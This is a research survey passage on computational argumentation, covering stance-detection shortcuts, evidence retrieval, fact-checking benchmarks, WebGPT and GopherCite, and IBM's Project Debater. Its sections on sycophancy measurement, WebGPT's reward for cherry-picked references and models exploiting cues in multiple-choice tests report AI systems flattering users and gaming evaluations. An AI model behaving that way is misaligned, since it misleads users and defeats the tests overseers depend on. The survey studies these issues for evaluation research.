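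Sometimes people don't need the target either. Li and Scarton (2023), in *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?*, studied replies to rumours on Twitter. In their test set, annotators could recognise 72% of the denials without seeing the rumour, because the replies contained phrases like "Fake news". A model can therefore score well without the target even when the dataset isn't flawed.

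But Li and Scarton looked separately at the replies that people could not classify without the rumour. On a measure that gives extra weight to support and denial, the program that was given the rumour scored 0.329 on these replies, and the one that was not scored 0.346. When they replaced the rumour with an unrelated one, 83% of the first program's "deny" labels on these replies stayed the same. A larger language model, based on Meta's LLaMA, did use the rumour, and its score on the full test set fell from 0.419 to 0.256 without it. However, the small trained model that was never given the rumour scored 0.477 on that set.

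Two other studies found much the same with BERT-type models. In *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022), BERT did about as well without the target as with it on the original test set. *Stanceformer* (2024) reports that hiding the target on the SemEval tweets lowered the performance of a version of BERT trained on Twitter by only 1.6%. That model also labelled a tweet saying that God "has it all worked out" as in favour of atheism.

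A program that ignores the target cannot detect stance, even if it scores well. It will give the same answer for two rival politicians when asked what a text implies about each. Researchers found similar shortcuts in other language tasks by hiding part of the input.

### Measuring a language model's slant and sycophancy

Researchers also want to know the stance of a language model's own answers. To measure political slant, they can ask the model about many policies and record which side it takes. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, they can ask the same question with different stated user views and check whether the answer changes.

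Suppose a model backs the preschool subsidy in 70 of 100 conversations with users who say they support it, and in 40 of 100 with users who say they oppose it. The gap of 30 percentage points measures sycophancy. The average, 55%, is a rough measure of the model's slant on this issue. A researcher who tested the model only with supporters would mistake part of the sycophancy for slant.

The sycophancy test changes one part of the input and keeps the rest the same, a safeguard that most of the tweet datasets lacked. Li and Scarton also did this when they swapped the rumours, though a good program's answer should often have changed in their test. In the sycophancy test, the answer should usually stay the same, at least on questions of fact. If the user wants help with a speech, adapting to their view may be reasonable.

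A slant questionnaire has no such safeguard unless its designers add one. If every question proposes something that the left favours, a model that agrees with almost anything will look left-wing. Kaushal and colleagues' negated targets suggest a remedy, which is to ask both whether the city should subsidise preschool and whether it should leave preschool unsubsidised. If a model answers yes to both, its answers show that it tends to agree but reveal little about its politics.

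Neither test solves the problem of telling which side an answer takes. Multiple-choice questions avoid it, but they may force the model to take a side when it would otherwise have declined. In free text, a refusal is not the same as a neutral view, just as a tweet without clues was not a neutral tweet. Free-text answers also have to be classified, often by another language model, which may repeat the mistakes of earlier programs. For example, an answer might warmly praise the user's concern for poor families and then advise against the subsidy. A classifier that relied on tone would count this as support and overestimate the sycophancy.

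Researchers can check for this by hiding the policy from the reader, or swapping it for another, and seeing whether the labels change. They can also compare the labels with people's, but people disagree about stance too. Li and colleagues describe a collection of online discussions in which agreement was 0.79 on where the parts of an argument begin and end, but only 0.63 on stance. A difference of a few points between two models may therefore come from the labelling. If most answers are balanced, a reader that labels every answer "balanced" will be right most of the time but miss every answer that takes a side, much as the Fake News Challenge winner missed the articles that disagreed.

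## What counts as evidence for a claim?

A news article can agree with a headline without giving anyone a reason to believe it. Stance detection identifies the agreement and stops there. Someone deciding whether to accept the claim needs evidence, meaning text offered to show that the claim is true, and has four questions to ask about it:

- Relevance: is the text about the same matter as the claim?
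- Support: if the text were true, would it make the claim more likely?
- Sufficiency: if the text were true, would it be enough to justify accepting the claim?
- Truth: is the text true?

Suppose a program looks for evidence for the preschool letter's claim that children who attend preschool do better at school, and finds three passages. A newspaper reports that a lottery gave 2,000 children preschool places, and that at age ten they read better than the 2,000 who lost. A parent writes online, "My daughter went to preschool and she is top of her class." The council's website says that the city has 40 preschools. The parent's and the council's statements are true, but the newspaper's report is false because the lottery never took place.

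| Passage | Relevant? | Supports the claim? | Sufficient? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper's lottery study | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Parent's story | Yes | Yes, weakly | No | Yes |
| Council's figure | Yes | No | No | Yes |

No passage passes all four tests, and the only passage that would justify the claim is false. A program that tested only for relevance and support would accept both the lottery study and the parent's story.

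Sufficiency also depends on how strong the claim is and what else is known. The parent's story would be enough for "some children who attend preschool do well at school". Even a real lottery study would not be enough if five larger ones had found no difference.

### Evidence for use in a debate

IBM's researchers wanted material for an automated debater, so they started with relevance and support as their criteria. In *Context Dependent Claim Detection* (2014), Levy, Bilu and colleagues introduced the task of finding claims that support or contest a given topic, and built a program that looked for them in Wikipedia articles. By 2017, simple heuristics that needed no labelled data had achieved higher precision while searching a whole corpus.

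*Show Me Your Evidence* (Rinott, Dankin and colleagues, 2015) then looked for passages that support a given claim. It distinguished three types of evidence, which it illustrated with the claim that performance-enhancing drugs can harm athletes' health. A study is a quantitative analysis, such as one that found more mood disorders among steroid users than in a control group. Expert evidence is testimony from a person or body with authority on the topic, such as a cancer agency's classification of steroids as probably carcinogenic. An anecdote describes particular people or episodes, such as an Olympic champion's miscarriages after drug abuse.

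Five annotators read each article and marked candidate passages, and another five confirmed or rejected them. For the claim that doping can damage health, they rejected a United Nations estimate of how many people use heroin and other drugs, because it does not support the claim, and the sentence "Doping can ultimately damage your health", because it only repeats the claim. Across the 39 topics used in the experiments, the annotators found 3,057 passages of evidence for 1,734 claims. Only 60% of claims had any evidence in the same article.

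The program considered every passage of one to three consecutive sentences within a paragraph. It scored each passage on whether it made sense by itself and whether it resembled the type of evidence sought. One useful pattern for expert evidence was a person or organisation followed within a few words by a verb such as "believe". The program discarded most passages at this stage, then ranked the rest by how closely they related to the claim.

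Rinott and colleagues scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank. If the highest-ranked correct passage is first for one claim and fourth for another, the score is (1 + 1/4)/2 = 0.625. Each score below is for one type of evidence and covers only claims that had evidence of that type in the article. A passage can belong to more than one type.

| Type | Passages in the data | Program | Word matching |
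|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 1,018 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Expert | 1,896 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Anecdote | 382 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

When the program also had to choose which claims to offer evidence for, its scores fell to 0.25 for studies, 0.34 for expert evidence and 0.04 for anecdotes. Anecdotes were rare in Wikipedia, and they tend to share fewer words with the claims they support.

All these scores measure relevance and support. The definition of evidence did not require a passage to be true or sufficient to justify the claim. Rinott and colleagues acknowledged that an anecdote's emotional force can support a claim in a discussion even though nobody could infer the claim's truth from it. The annotators also accepted a passage as evidence for the claim "aid is ineffective" even though someone arguing that aid often works could quote the same figures. The passage quoted one person's estimate that a third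 of Dutch development aid succeeds, a third fails and the effect of the rest is unclear.

The search was one-sided too. The annotators marked only passages that supported a claim, and the program was not built to look for evidence against it. That suits a debater arguing for one side, but a person trying to find out whether aid works would need evidence for and against.

### Whether the support is enough

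Stab and Gurevych (2017), in *Recognizing Insufficiently Supported Arguments in Argumentative Essays*, returned to the 402 student essays they had used for parsing and tested directly whether the arguments had enough support. They took their criteria from the philosophers Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair. In a good argument, every premise counts in favour of the claim, every premise is an undisputed fact or common knowledge, and the premises together provide enough evidence (sufficiency). The second criterion, which Johnson and Blair call acceptability, is close to requiring that the premises be true.

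One essay claimed that tourism harms the natural habitats of destination countries, citing only damage to the Great Barrier Reef. The example is relevant and may well be accurate, but one reef cannot establish a claim about destination countries in general.

Three annotators judged 433 arguments as sufficient or insufficient. All three agreed on 91%, with a kappa of 0.77. In the full set of 1,029 arguments, 34% were insufficient. Many disagreements concerned claims with a modal verb, such as "Watching television too often can have a negative effect on communication abilities". A single example is enough to support a claim that something can happen, but annotators tended to overlook the modal verb. One annotator also marked far fewer arguments as insufficient than the others, and the arguments in dispute had comparatively many premises. This may mean that people mistake length for support.

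Stab and Gurevych then trained a neural network to make the same judgement. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 91% for the annotators when scored against one another and 66% for always answering "sufficient". The network relied partly on wording. The words most informative about sufficiency included "example", "my" and "friend", and 35 of the 41 sufficient arguments that the network misclassified in every run contained an example. Many of these had enough other premises to support the claim without the example.

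Agreement was much lower on the other two criteria. Two annotators who judged 100 arguments had a kappa of 0.44 for relevance and 0.26 for acceptability. This is partly because only 14% of premises were unacceptable, and kappa tends to be low for rare labels. Another reason is that readers may have to look up whether a premise is true, whereas they can judge sufficiency from the argument itself.

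### Searching for arguments

Two search engines took argument retrieval beyond Wikipedia. Wachsmuth, Potthast and colleagues described one of them, the prototype of args.me, in *Building an Argument Search Engine for the Web* (2017). They filled it with 291,440 arguments from five online debate sites. They considered argument mining too unreliable for the open web, so they used the sites' layout to identify conclusions and premises. The engine ranked arguments by how well their words matched the query, and tended to put short ones higher.

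The *ArgumenText* search engine (Stab, Daxenberger and colleagues, 2018) searched 400 million web documents for pages about a topic, then classified each sentence in the top results as an argument for the topic, an argument against it or no argument. "Cloning should be permitted" does not count as an argument because it gives no reason. "It carries a risk of genetic defects" counts as an argument against cloning, whether or not the risk is real.

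Three students compared 1,529 of the engine's results, on three topics, with lists of arguments that experts had compiled for the website ProCon.org. The engine found 89% of the experts' arguments, and 12% of the students' votes went to valid arguments that the experts had not listed. But on average 47% of the results were not arguments, made no sense or were on the wrong side.

Neither engine ranked arguments by whether their premises were true. ArgumenText let users exclude websites they considered unreliable, but showed all of them by default. It also displayed a score beside each sentence. For example, the statement that self-driving cars could significantly reduce congestion and accidents scored 0.977. This number is the program's confidence that the sentence is an argument in favour of self-driving cars, though a user could easily read it as the probability that the statement is true.

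Wachsmuth and colleagues asked whether the best arguments are only those with good reasoning from acceptable premises, or also those "that may be fallacious, yet, persuasive". A search engine that learned its ranking from users' clicks would in effect count both kinds among the best.

### A verdict that has to come with its evidence

Fact-checking researchers scored systems partly on whether their evidence was sufficient. For *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), annotators wrote claims based on Wikipedia sentences and then altered them, for example by negating them or swapping one name for another. Other annotators labelled each of the 185,445 claims "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also selected the sentences that justified the verdict. Their guideline was to ask whether someone with only those sentences would have strong reason to believe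 the claim was true or false.

Annotators often had to decide whether evidence that bore on a claim was enough to settle it. One claim was that Shakira is Canadian. Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, which counts against the claim, but people can hold two citizenships. So Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose "not enough info" unless they found more explicit evidence. When the researchers checked 227 examples themselves, only four had the wrong verdict. Most of the other annotation errors were correct verdicts with insufficient evidence.

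A program's "supported" or "refuted" verdict counted as correct only if the program also gave a complete set of the right sentences as evidence. The researchers' own system retrieved five Wikipedia pages, picked five sentences and passed them to a classifier. It chose the right label for 50.9% of the test claims, but its score fell to 31.9% when it also had to provide the evidence. A program that always answered "not enough info" would have scored higher, at 33.3%, because that was the right answer for a third of the test claims and it required no evidence.

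The system's main weakness was finding the evidence. When researchers gave the classifier the correct sentences, it labelled 81% of the claims in the development set correctly. The strict score slightly understated the system's performance, because in 22% of the errors the researchers examined, the system had found valid evidence that the annotators had missed.

FEVER's annotators judged claims against Wikipedia alone, so the dataset does not test whether claims are true. Wikipedia was sometimes inconsistent, ranking Pakistan's economy 41st in the world in one place and 42nd in another. For this reason, Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false".

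### Language models that quote their sources

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to answer questions with the help of a web browser. The model issued text commands to search, follow links and quote passages from pages, then wrote an answer using the quotes as references. The researchers also trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The best version wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest.

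The references were meant to help the raters, because checking an arbitrary claim can require expertise and hours of research. Checking how well a set of sources supports the claim is easier, and raters agree more when they do it. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best version's answers to those of people using the same browser.

Like the work on mined evidence, this method separates support from truth, and it has the same weakness. On a test of common misconceptions, 75% of the model's answers were true. But when asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Nakano and colleagues present this answer as an example of relying on an unreliable source.

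*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system from DeepMind. When the model began a quotation, the software restricted it to text that appeared word for word in a retrieved document. Raters then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it. The restriction prevents invented quotations, but an accurate quotation can still come from a page that is wrong or omit a qualification in the next sentence.

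### Models that check other models' sources

Developers now often use a second language model to check whether an answer agrees with its sources. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho (2026), measured how much the check depends on what the second model is given. In one example, an assistant retrieved three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that they did not give a cost. A model given only the answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When the same model was also given the passages, it pointed out that one gave a price range per square foot.

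Three checking models judged statements from a benchmark that labels whether a source supports each one. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported statements a model flags and the share of supported ones it doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Access to the source made more difference than the choice of model, even though the most expensive model cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

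A score of 0.78 still leaves many errors. Suppose a research agent writes a report with 100 cited statements, ten of which their sources do not support, and the checking model correctly classifies 78% of both the supported and the unsupported statements. It will flag about eight of the ten unsupported statements and about 20 of the 90 supported ones, so most of its warnings will be false alarms. The real proportion of unsupported statements could be higher or lower, since Kumar and colleagues tested the checkers and did not measure how often chatbots' sources fail to support their statements.

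Given only the most relevant 11% of a source, a model still found 98% of the errors it found with the whole source. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised false alarms per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. Irrelevant material also made models worse at answering questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was right 95% of the time with all the relevant material, 45% with none and only 20% with irrelevant material. Most of the numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues derived from their theory failed, so these measurements are more useful than the theory.

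A checking model that sees only the source can assess whether the source supports the answer, but not whether better studies contradict that answer.

### Did alignment research drop sufficiency?

Nakano and colleagues told WebGPT's raters that references should be trustworthy and support the answer, and GopherCite's raters also judged support. A careful rater would probably not call a broad answer supported if its only reference was one parent's story. It is therefore unfair to both projects to say that alignment research kept the requirement that a claim have a source but dropped the requirement that the evidence be sufficient.

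But neither system treated sufficiency as a separate question. WebGPT's raters could record extra judgements about an answer, but the reward model learned only from their overall preference between two answers. If a rater preferred a clear answer with thin evidence to a clumsy one with good evidence, the reward model got no signal that the preferred answer's evidence was weaker.

In the most important counter-example, Nakano and colleagues warned that their own method rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even when those references do not fairly reflect the evidence. The lottery study and the five larger ones show this problem, which judging each quotation more carefully would not solve. Nakano and colleagues suggested that debate could bring out evidence on both sides, but they did not test it. Debate would help only if the judge verified the opposing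 evidence instead of repeating the critic.

FEVER is a counter-example from outside alignment research, because its scoring required a complete set of evidence. It covers only part of the problem, since most of its claims were short statements of fact that a few sentences could settle. Judging a claim such as "aid is ineffective" requires weighing a large and conflicting literature.

FEVER and WebGPT cite little of the older work on evidence. Neither cites Levy, Rinott, or Stab and Gurevych's study of sufficiency, whereas ArgumenText cites both Levy and Rinott, and the args.me paper cites Rinott. FEVER did draw on stance detection, since one of its baseline classifiers was the system that placed third in the Fake News Challenge. WebGPT credits a 2021 paper on search engines by Metzler and colleagues with the idea of using references.

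This evidence suggests that WebGPT's separation of support from truth was a rediscovery. WebGPT did not use Stab and Gurevych's finding about sufficiency, though it could have helped. They had shown that people can agree on whether premises are sufficient, at least in short student essays, but agree much less on whether premises are acceptable. A developer could therefore ask raters about sufficiency separately and expect fairly consistent answers. Raters would need a different procedure to detect cherry-picking, because they cannot notice missing evidence unless someone looks for it.

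## Did high test scores mean that programs understood arguments?

FEVER gave no credit for a correct verdict without the right evidence, but most tests in computational argumentation gave full credit for any correct answer, however the program reached it. A test on unstated premises shows how misleading the resulting scores could be.

### Choosing the missing warrant

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), in *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, gave programs a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, and asked which warrant connects the reason to the claim. One item, slightly reworded, is:

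- Claim: Google is not a harmful monopoly
- Reason: Nobody has to use Google
- Warrant 1: Other search engines don't redirect to Google
- Warrant 2: All other search engines redirect to Google

Warrant 1 is correct. If warrant 2 were true, people who chose another search engine would end up at Google anyway, and the reason would fit the opposite claim. To see this, a reader has to know that Google is a search engine and what redirection has to do with monopoly.

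The arguments came from readers' comments on *New York Times* debates. Paid online workers wrote a warrant that made the reason support the opposite claim. They then changed the warrant as little as possible so that the reason supported the original claim. This produced 1,970 items whose two warrants were worded very similarly.

In a trial, 173 people averaged 79.8%, and those with extensive training in reasoning averaged 90.9%. The best program scored 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Habernal and colleagues concluded that a program could not solve the task just by detecting which words occurred.

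### BERT and the word "not"

Then BERT scored 77%. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, were surprised, because nobody had given BERT the world knowledge that the items seemed to need. Its best run came within three points of what they called the untrained human baseline. (That figure was in fact the average for all 173 people, some of whom had training.)

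They looked for words that gave the answer away, and the strongest was "not". In 64% of items, only one of the two warrants contained it, and in those items that warrant was correct 61% of the time. A program that followed this cue where it could and guessed elsewhere would get

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 0.57

of the items right. The workers probably created the cue themselves, since adding "not" is the easiest way to reverse a sentence.

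In the test items alone, however, the warrant with "not" was correct only 52% of the time, so this word cannot explain BERT's score of 77%. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and BERT relied on "not" less than simpler programs did. BERT apparently learned to combine many small cues.

To find out how well BERT could perform using cues alone, they trained and tested it on incomplete items. They also built a mirrored test, in which each item is paired with a copy that has the claim negated and the other warrant correct. In the copy of the Google item, the claim is that Google is a harmful monopoly, the reason is unchanged, and the correct warrant is now that all other search engines redirect to Google.

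| What BERT received | Original test, best run | Original test, median run | Mirrored test, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 71.2% | 53.3% |
| Reason and warrants | 75.0% | 57.4% | 50.2% |
| Claim and warrants | 73.2% | 50.3% | 51.8% |
| Warrants only | 71.2% | 67.5% | 50.2% |

BERT still reached 71% when it was given only the warrants, with no argument to match them to. Niven and Kao added the four points gained from the reason and the two gained from the claim, for a total of 77%, and concluded that cues explained the whole score. This sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because it uses only the best runs, and in the median run BERT did worse with the reason than without it.

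The mirrored test is more convincing. Each pair of warrants appears twice with opposite answers, so a program that looks only at the warrants must get one of the two wrong. The mirroring does not penalize a program that follows the argument. BERT's median score still fell to 50%, even though it received the complete items.

Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is fair for the programs they trained, but it does not show that BERT could never learn the task, because programs could do well on the original training items while ignoring the claim. When they added mirrored items to the training data, BERT did better than guessing, though they attributed this to word patterns that linked claims to warrants.

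Habernal and colleagues had come close to finding the problem. When they added mirrored items to their own training data, their programs' accuracy had fallen to chance, which they attributed to the similar wording of the opposing claims. They were right that the task they had defined could not be solved from words alone, but programs could still answer many of the items in their dataset that way.

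### Hiding part of the input

Training BERT on the warrants alone is a partial-input test, in which the researcher removes something the task requires and checks whether the score drops. Kaushal and colleagues did the same when they hid the target from a stance classifier. The method comes from research on programs that judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) recounts that programs given only the second sentence still did better than guessing on standard datasets.

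If a program still scores well when part of the input is removed, the remaining part must contain a cue to the answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that this does not prove that programs given the full input use that cue. If the score drops sharply, the data may still contain cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers planted a code for the answer and split it between the two sentences. Neither half alone gave any information about the answer, so the data passed the partial-input test, but a program with both halves could read off every answer.

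A better way to find out whether a program uses a cue is to change the cue and keep everything else the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* does this with AI judges that look for the mistake in a record of an AI agent's work. It moves a suspected cue but not the mistake, so if the judge's answer changes, the cue caused the change.

### Seventeen datasets

Researchers can also train a program on one dataset and test it on another. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025) did this in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* for the basic task of deciding whether a sentence is an argument. They reviewed 52 datasets and used 17, including Stab and Gurevych's essays and Rinott and colleagues' Wikipedia evidence. They drew 1,700 sentences from each of the 17, half of them arguments. They scored programs by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "argument" and "not an argument". Because half the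 sentences were arguments, guessing would score about 0.5.

The study tested four models: BERT, two close relatives, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and WRAP, which had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on any topic. When the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best model scored 0.79 on average. When they came from different datasets, 97% of the results were below 0.79, 62% below 0.65 and 8% below 0.5.

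One dataset counted a sentence as an argument if it contained one of five markers, such as "so", "if" or "but". Models trained on it scored up to 0.96 on its own test and no more than 0.63 on any other. Some models did transfer well. BERT scored 0.82 on medical abstracts after training on other scientific literature, and WRAP scored 0.79 on Wikipedia sentences after training on online debates about vaccination.

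Feger and colleagues then removed function words, discourse markers such as "because", and punctuation, which deleted about half the words. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The table gives average scores, first for models trained on one dataset and then for models trained on all the datasets except the one used for testing.

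| Model | One dataset | One dataset, words removed | Sixteen datasets | Sixteen datasets, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

When the models were trained on one dataset, the scores of three of the four hardly changed. Feger and colleagues infer that these models had learned what arguments tend to be about instead of how people construct them. The first column is a poor basis for that inference, because its scores were so close to what guessing would produce that they had little room to fall.

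Results within a single dataset are more informative. Without function words, the best score fell by 0.07 on average. It fell only from 0.89 to 0.87 on medical abstracts, but from 0.96 to 0.59 on the dataset defined by five markers. The models therefore used function words, but on many datasets they could do nearly as well without them.

Using the WRAP model and training on more datasets both helped. WRAP did best overall, and removing function words lowered its score the most, which suggests that it had been using them. Training on sixteen datasets raised every model's average score, but even the best model fell between 0.02 and 0.39 short of the score from training on the test dataset itself. Feger and colleagues recommend building benchmarks from combined datasets.

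Shortcuts only partly explain why models transfer poorly between datasets, because the datasets also define arguments differently. Good transfer would not prove that a model had avoided shortcuts, since *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found that question-answering datasets often share the same shortcuts.

The study also tested no large language models, as Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) note in *ArgBench*. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4.1, on 46 argumentation tasks. When they trained models on all but one task, the models generalised to the remaining task only to a limited extent. This experiment tested generalisation to new tasks, whereas Feger and colleagues tested it on new datasets for the same task.

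*ArgBench* takes its warrant task from Habernal and colleagues' dataset, and lists the input as a claim and two warrants, without the reason given for the claim. If the models did not receive the reason, this was a partial-input test, and BERT's best run on the same input scored 73%.

Larger models can learn shortcuts from flawed training data. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) describes a language model trained to check claims. In its training dataset, missing evidence text perfectly predicted the label "not enough information". The model's performance collapsed on a second dataset that lacked this signal.

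### Truthfulness tests that surface cues can pass

Developers widely use TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, to measure whether language models are truthful. Its original multiple-choice version had one correct answer and several incorrect ones, some of which were paraphrases of each other. If the options are "It gives you warts", "It causes warts" and "Nothing happens", the first two mean the same thing, so only the last can be the single correct answer, whatever the question was. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could in theory score 79.6% without the question.

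The benchmark's creators responded with a version that has two options per question, matched in format and length where possible. In the announcement, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) argued that earlier results were probably still valid. Nearly all models did better with two options than with the original five or six, so the extra options had apparently not helped them. This is weak evidence, because two options are also easier to guess from.

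The new version still had cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on the answer options alone, and it chose correctly 83% of the time. Some of that accuracy may come from knowledge, because a model can recognise a false statement without seeing the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) offers a way to separate knowledge from cues. It has models guess both the hidden question and the answer, and reports a shortcut only if they get the answer right and the question wrong.

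Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested a classifier that had no knowledge to draw on. It received only six numbers for each answer, including its length, how many negations it contained and how much it hedged. It was right 68.9% of the time, or 62.5% without the negation count. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This difference is partly legitimate, since the truth about a misconception is often "No". But a developer who trained a model on these questions could reward it for denying things.

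Namjoo and colleagues tested that danger with 131 new question-and-answer pairs in which the false answers were longer and contained the negations and hedges. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using TruthfulQA as training data. The classifier for Meta's Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 27% of the time, far below guessing, but 45% of the time after training on a cleaned version of TruthfulQA. Five of the nine classifiers showed statistically significant improvement. These results show that training on the benchmark can teach classifiers to rely on these cues, but not that chatbots use them when they take the test.

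HaluEval, which tests whether models can spot invented answers, is much worse. Its invented answers average 11.2 words, compared with 2.3 for its accurate ones. Given one of each, the six-number classifier would rank them correctly about 97% of the time. HaluBench, a later benchmark, copied 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval, and those examples have the same flaw.

In a safety test, a cue can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. WMDP-Bio uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge related to biological weapons, so a low score is reassuring. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest answer is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions. A model whose developers had removed the knowledge could still raise its score by choosing the longest answer.

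### Checks by the designers

Some researchers now look for such cues before they rely on a test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, gave three language models the answer options from the WMDP-Bio test without the questions. All three chose the correct answer for the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, so the study also reported results on the other 868 alone.

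*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) presents a benchmark whose two-option mode shuffles the option letters and tests models with a prompt format that they did not see in training. This stops a model from relying on letters or layout, but not on the wording of the answers. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) reports a check for surface cues in its own dataset of replies, which were written at five levels of warmth. Seven surface features were enough to identify the level 43% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. The paper recommends such a check before anyone accepts a dataset of this kind.

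Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the multiple-choice options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model compares it with a reference answer. On mathematics problems, this grading method agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the model's written answers (chance-corrected agreement of 0.97, compared with 0.26 for multiple choice). The method needs questions with a definite answer, so it suits tests of factual truthfulness better than tests of whether a model is candid about its own mistakes.

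Better distractors, the wrong answers in a multiple-choice question, may not be enough to stop models from exploiting the options. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without the options. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at exploiting them, and harder distractors did not reliably prevent this.

Alignment benchmarks do receive partial-input tests, but outsiders found the flaws in TruthfulQA and HaluEval only after both were in wide use. The method comes mainly from research on whether one sentence implies another. Namjoo and colleagues cite and build on that research, but mention Niven and Kao only for their definition of a cue.

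Niven and Kao's mirroring would be a useful addition. For every question whose true answer begins with "No", a designer could add a related one whose true answer begins with "Yes", so that an answer's opening word no longer indicated whether it was true. Namjoo and colleagues instead deleted the worst questions, which left 476 of 790 pairs and reduced their classifier's accuracy to 52%. Deleting questions takes less work than adding them, because someone has to verify the answer to every new one.

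## How did automated debate systems work, and how good were they?

Choosing a warrant or labelling a stance is only one step in arguing. A debating program has to find arguments for its side, answer an opponent and keep an audience listening. A multiple-choice test can't measure all of that, so developers also had to work out how to judge these programs.

The earliest programs that argued could handle only subjects their designers had encoded by hand, so none could have debated a topic announced 15 minutes beforehand. In the early 1980s, Flowers, McGuire and Birnbaum built one that could take either the Israeli or the Arab side in an argument about who started the 1967 war. Later that decade, Kevin Ashley's HYPO argued about trade secrets. It cited the past case most helpful to one side, answered for the other side by pointing out how that case differed or citing another, and then replied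 for the first side. In the 1990s, Ingrid Zukerman's group built a program that used a model of the reader's beliefs to choose which premises to state.

### Inside Project Debater

*An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes Project Debater, which IBM began developing in 2012. The system took part in a simplified form of university debating. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare after hearing the motion, the proposal under debate. The two sides then alternated, each giving two speeches of up to four minutes and a closing statement of up to two minutes.

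The team divided the work among four modules. *Advances in Debating Technologies* (Slonim, 2021), a tutorial by IBM researchers, illustrates several of them with the motion "We should increase the use of telemedicine".

The first module mined arguments from about 400 million newspaper articles, which contained some 10 billion sentences. It built on the team's earlier work on finding claims and evidence in Wikipedia. Before any debate, the system indexed each sentence by its words and by the Wikipedia concepts it referred to, so a search for "physical punishment" would also find "physical discipline". Once it had the motion, it searched for patterns typical of arguments, such as a word like "research" followed by "that", then the topic, then a positive or negative word. Neural networks then ranked the results.

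Ranking was necessary because many sentences about a topic are no use in a debate. If the motion is that blood donation should be mandatory, a finding that donors have fewer heart attacks helps, but the fact that students give about 80% of the blood collected in one country doesn't.

A stance classifier then sorted the arguments by side. The version used in 2019 classified 95% of claims and at least 90% of evidence correctly when it could skip the tenth it was least sure of. Bar-Haim and colleagues' 2017 program classified 63% of claims correctly when it had to judge all of them. The newer version had roughly ten times as much training data, but its task was also easier because the mined arguments were simpler and always mentioned the topic.

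The second module, the argument knowledge base, supplied general arguments that a search for sentences mentioning the topic would miss, such as arguments about new technology in a debate on telemedicine. The researchers defined about 50 recurring themes and stocked each with claims, quotations, jokes and replies that people had written or edited. A classifier had to decide which themes suited a motion. Slonim gave the example of black markets in an interview with Amer in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. An opponent of banning alcohol or the organ trade may warn that a black market will emerge, but that warning does not suit a debate about banning internet cookies.

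Telemedicine matched the technology theme. The system opened its speech by praising technology's importance to human progress and called itself "a prime example of [technology's] power". It then said that telemedicine was more reliable than the conventional alternatives. The researchers had written the technology texts to fit many motions, so the claim about reliability was apparently not based on evidence about telemedicine.

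The third module handled rebuttal. It paired each claim the opponent might make with a reply, converted the opponent's speech to text, and checked which of the claims had come up. One expected claim was that telemedicine is unpleasant for both patients and doctors. The reply quoted the interim mental health chief at Niagara Health, who said telemedicine had been a positive experience for patients, families and staff. That is relevant expert testimony, but one manager's impression is hardly enough to settle the question.

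With this method, the system always had something prepared to say about a claim it recognised. If the opponent made an argument that was not on the list, the system could at best give a stock response to a word such as "harmful".

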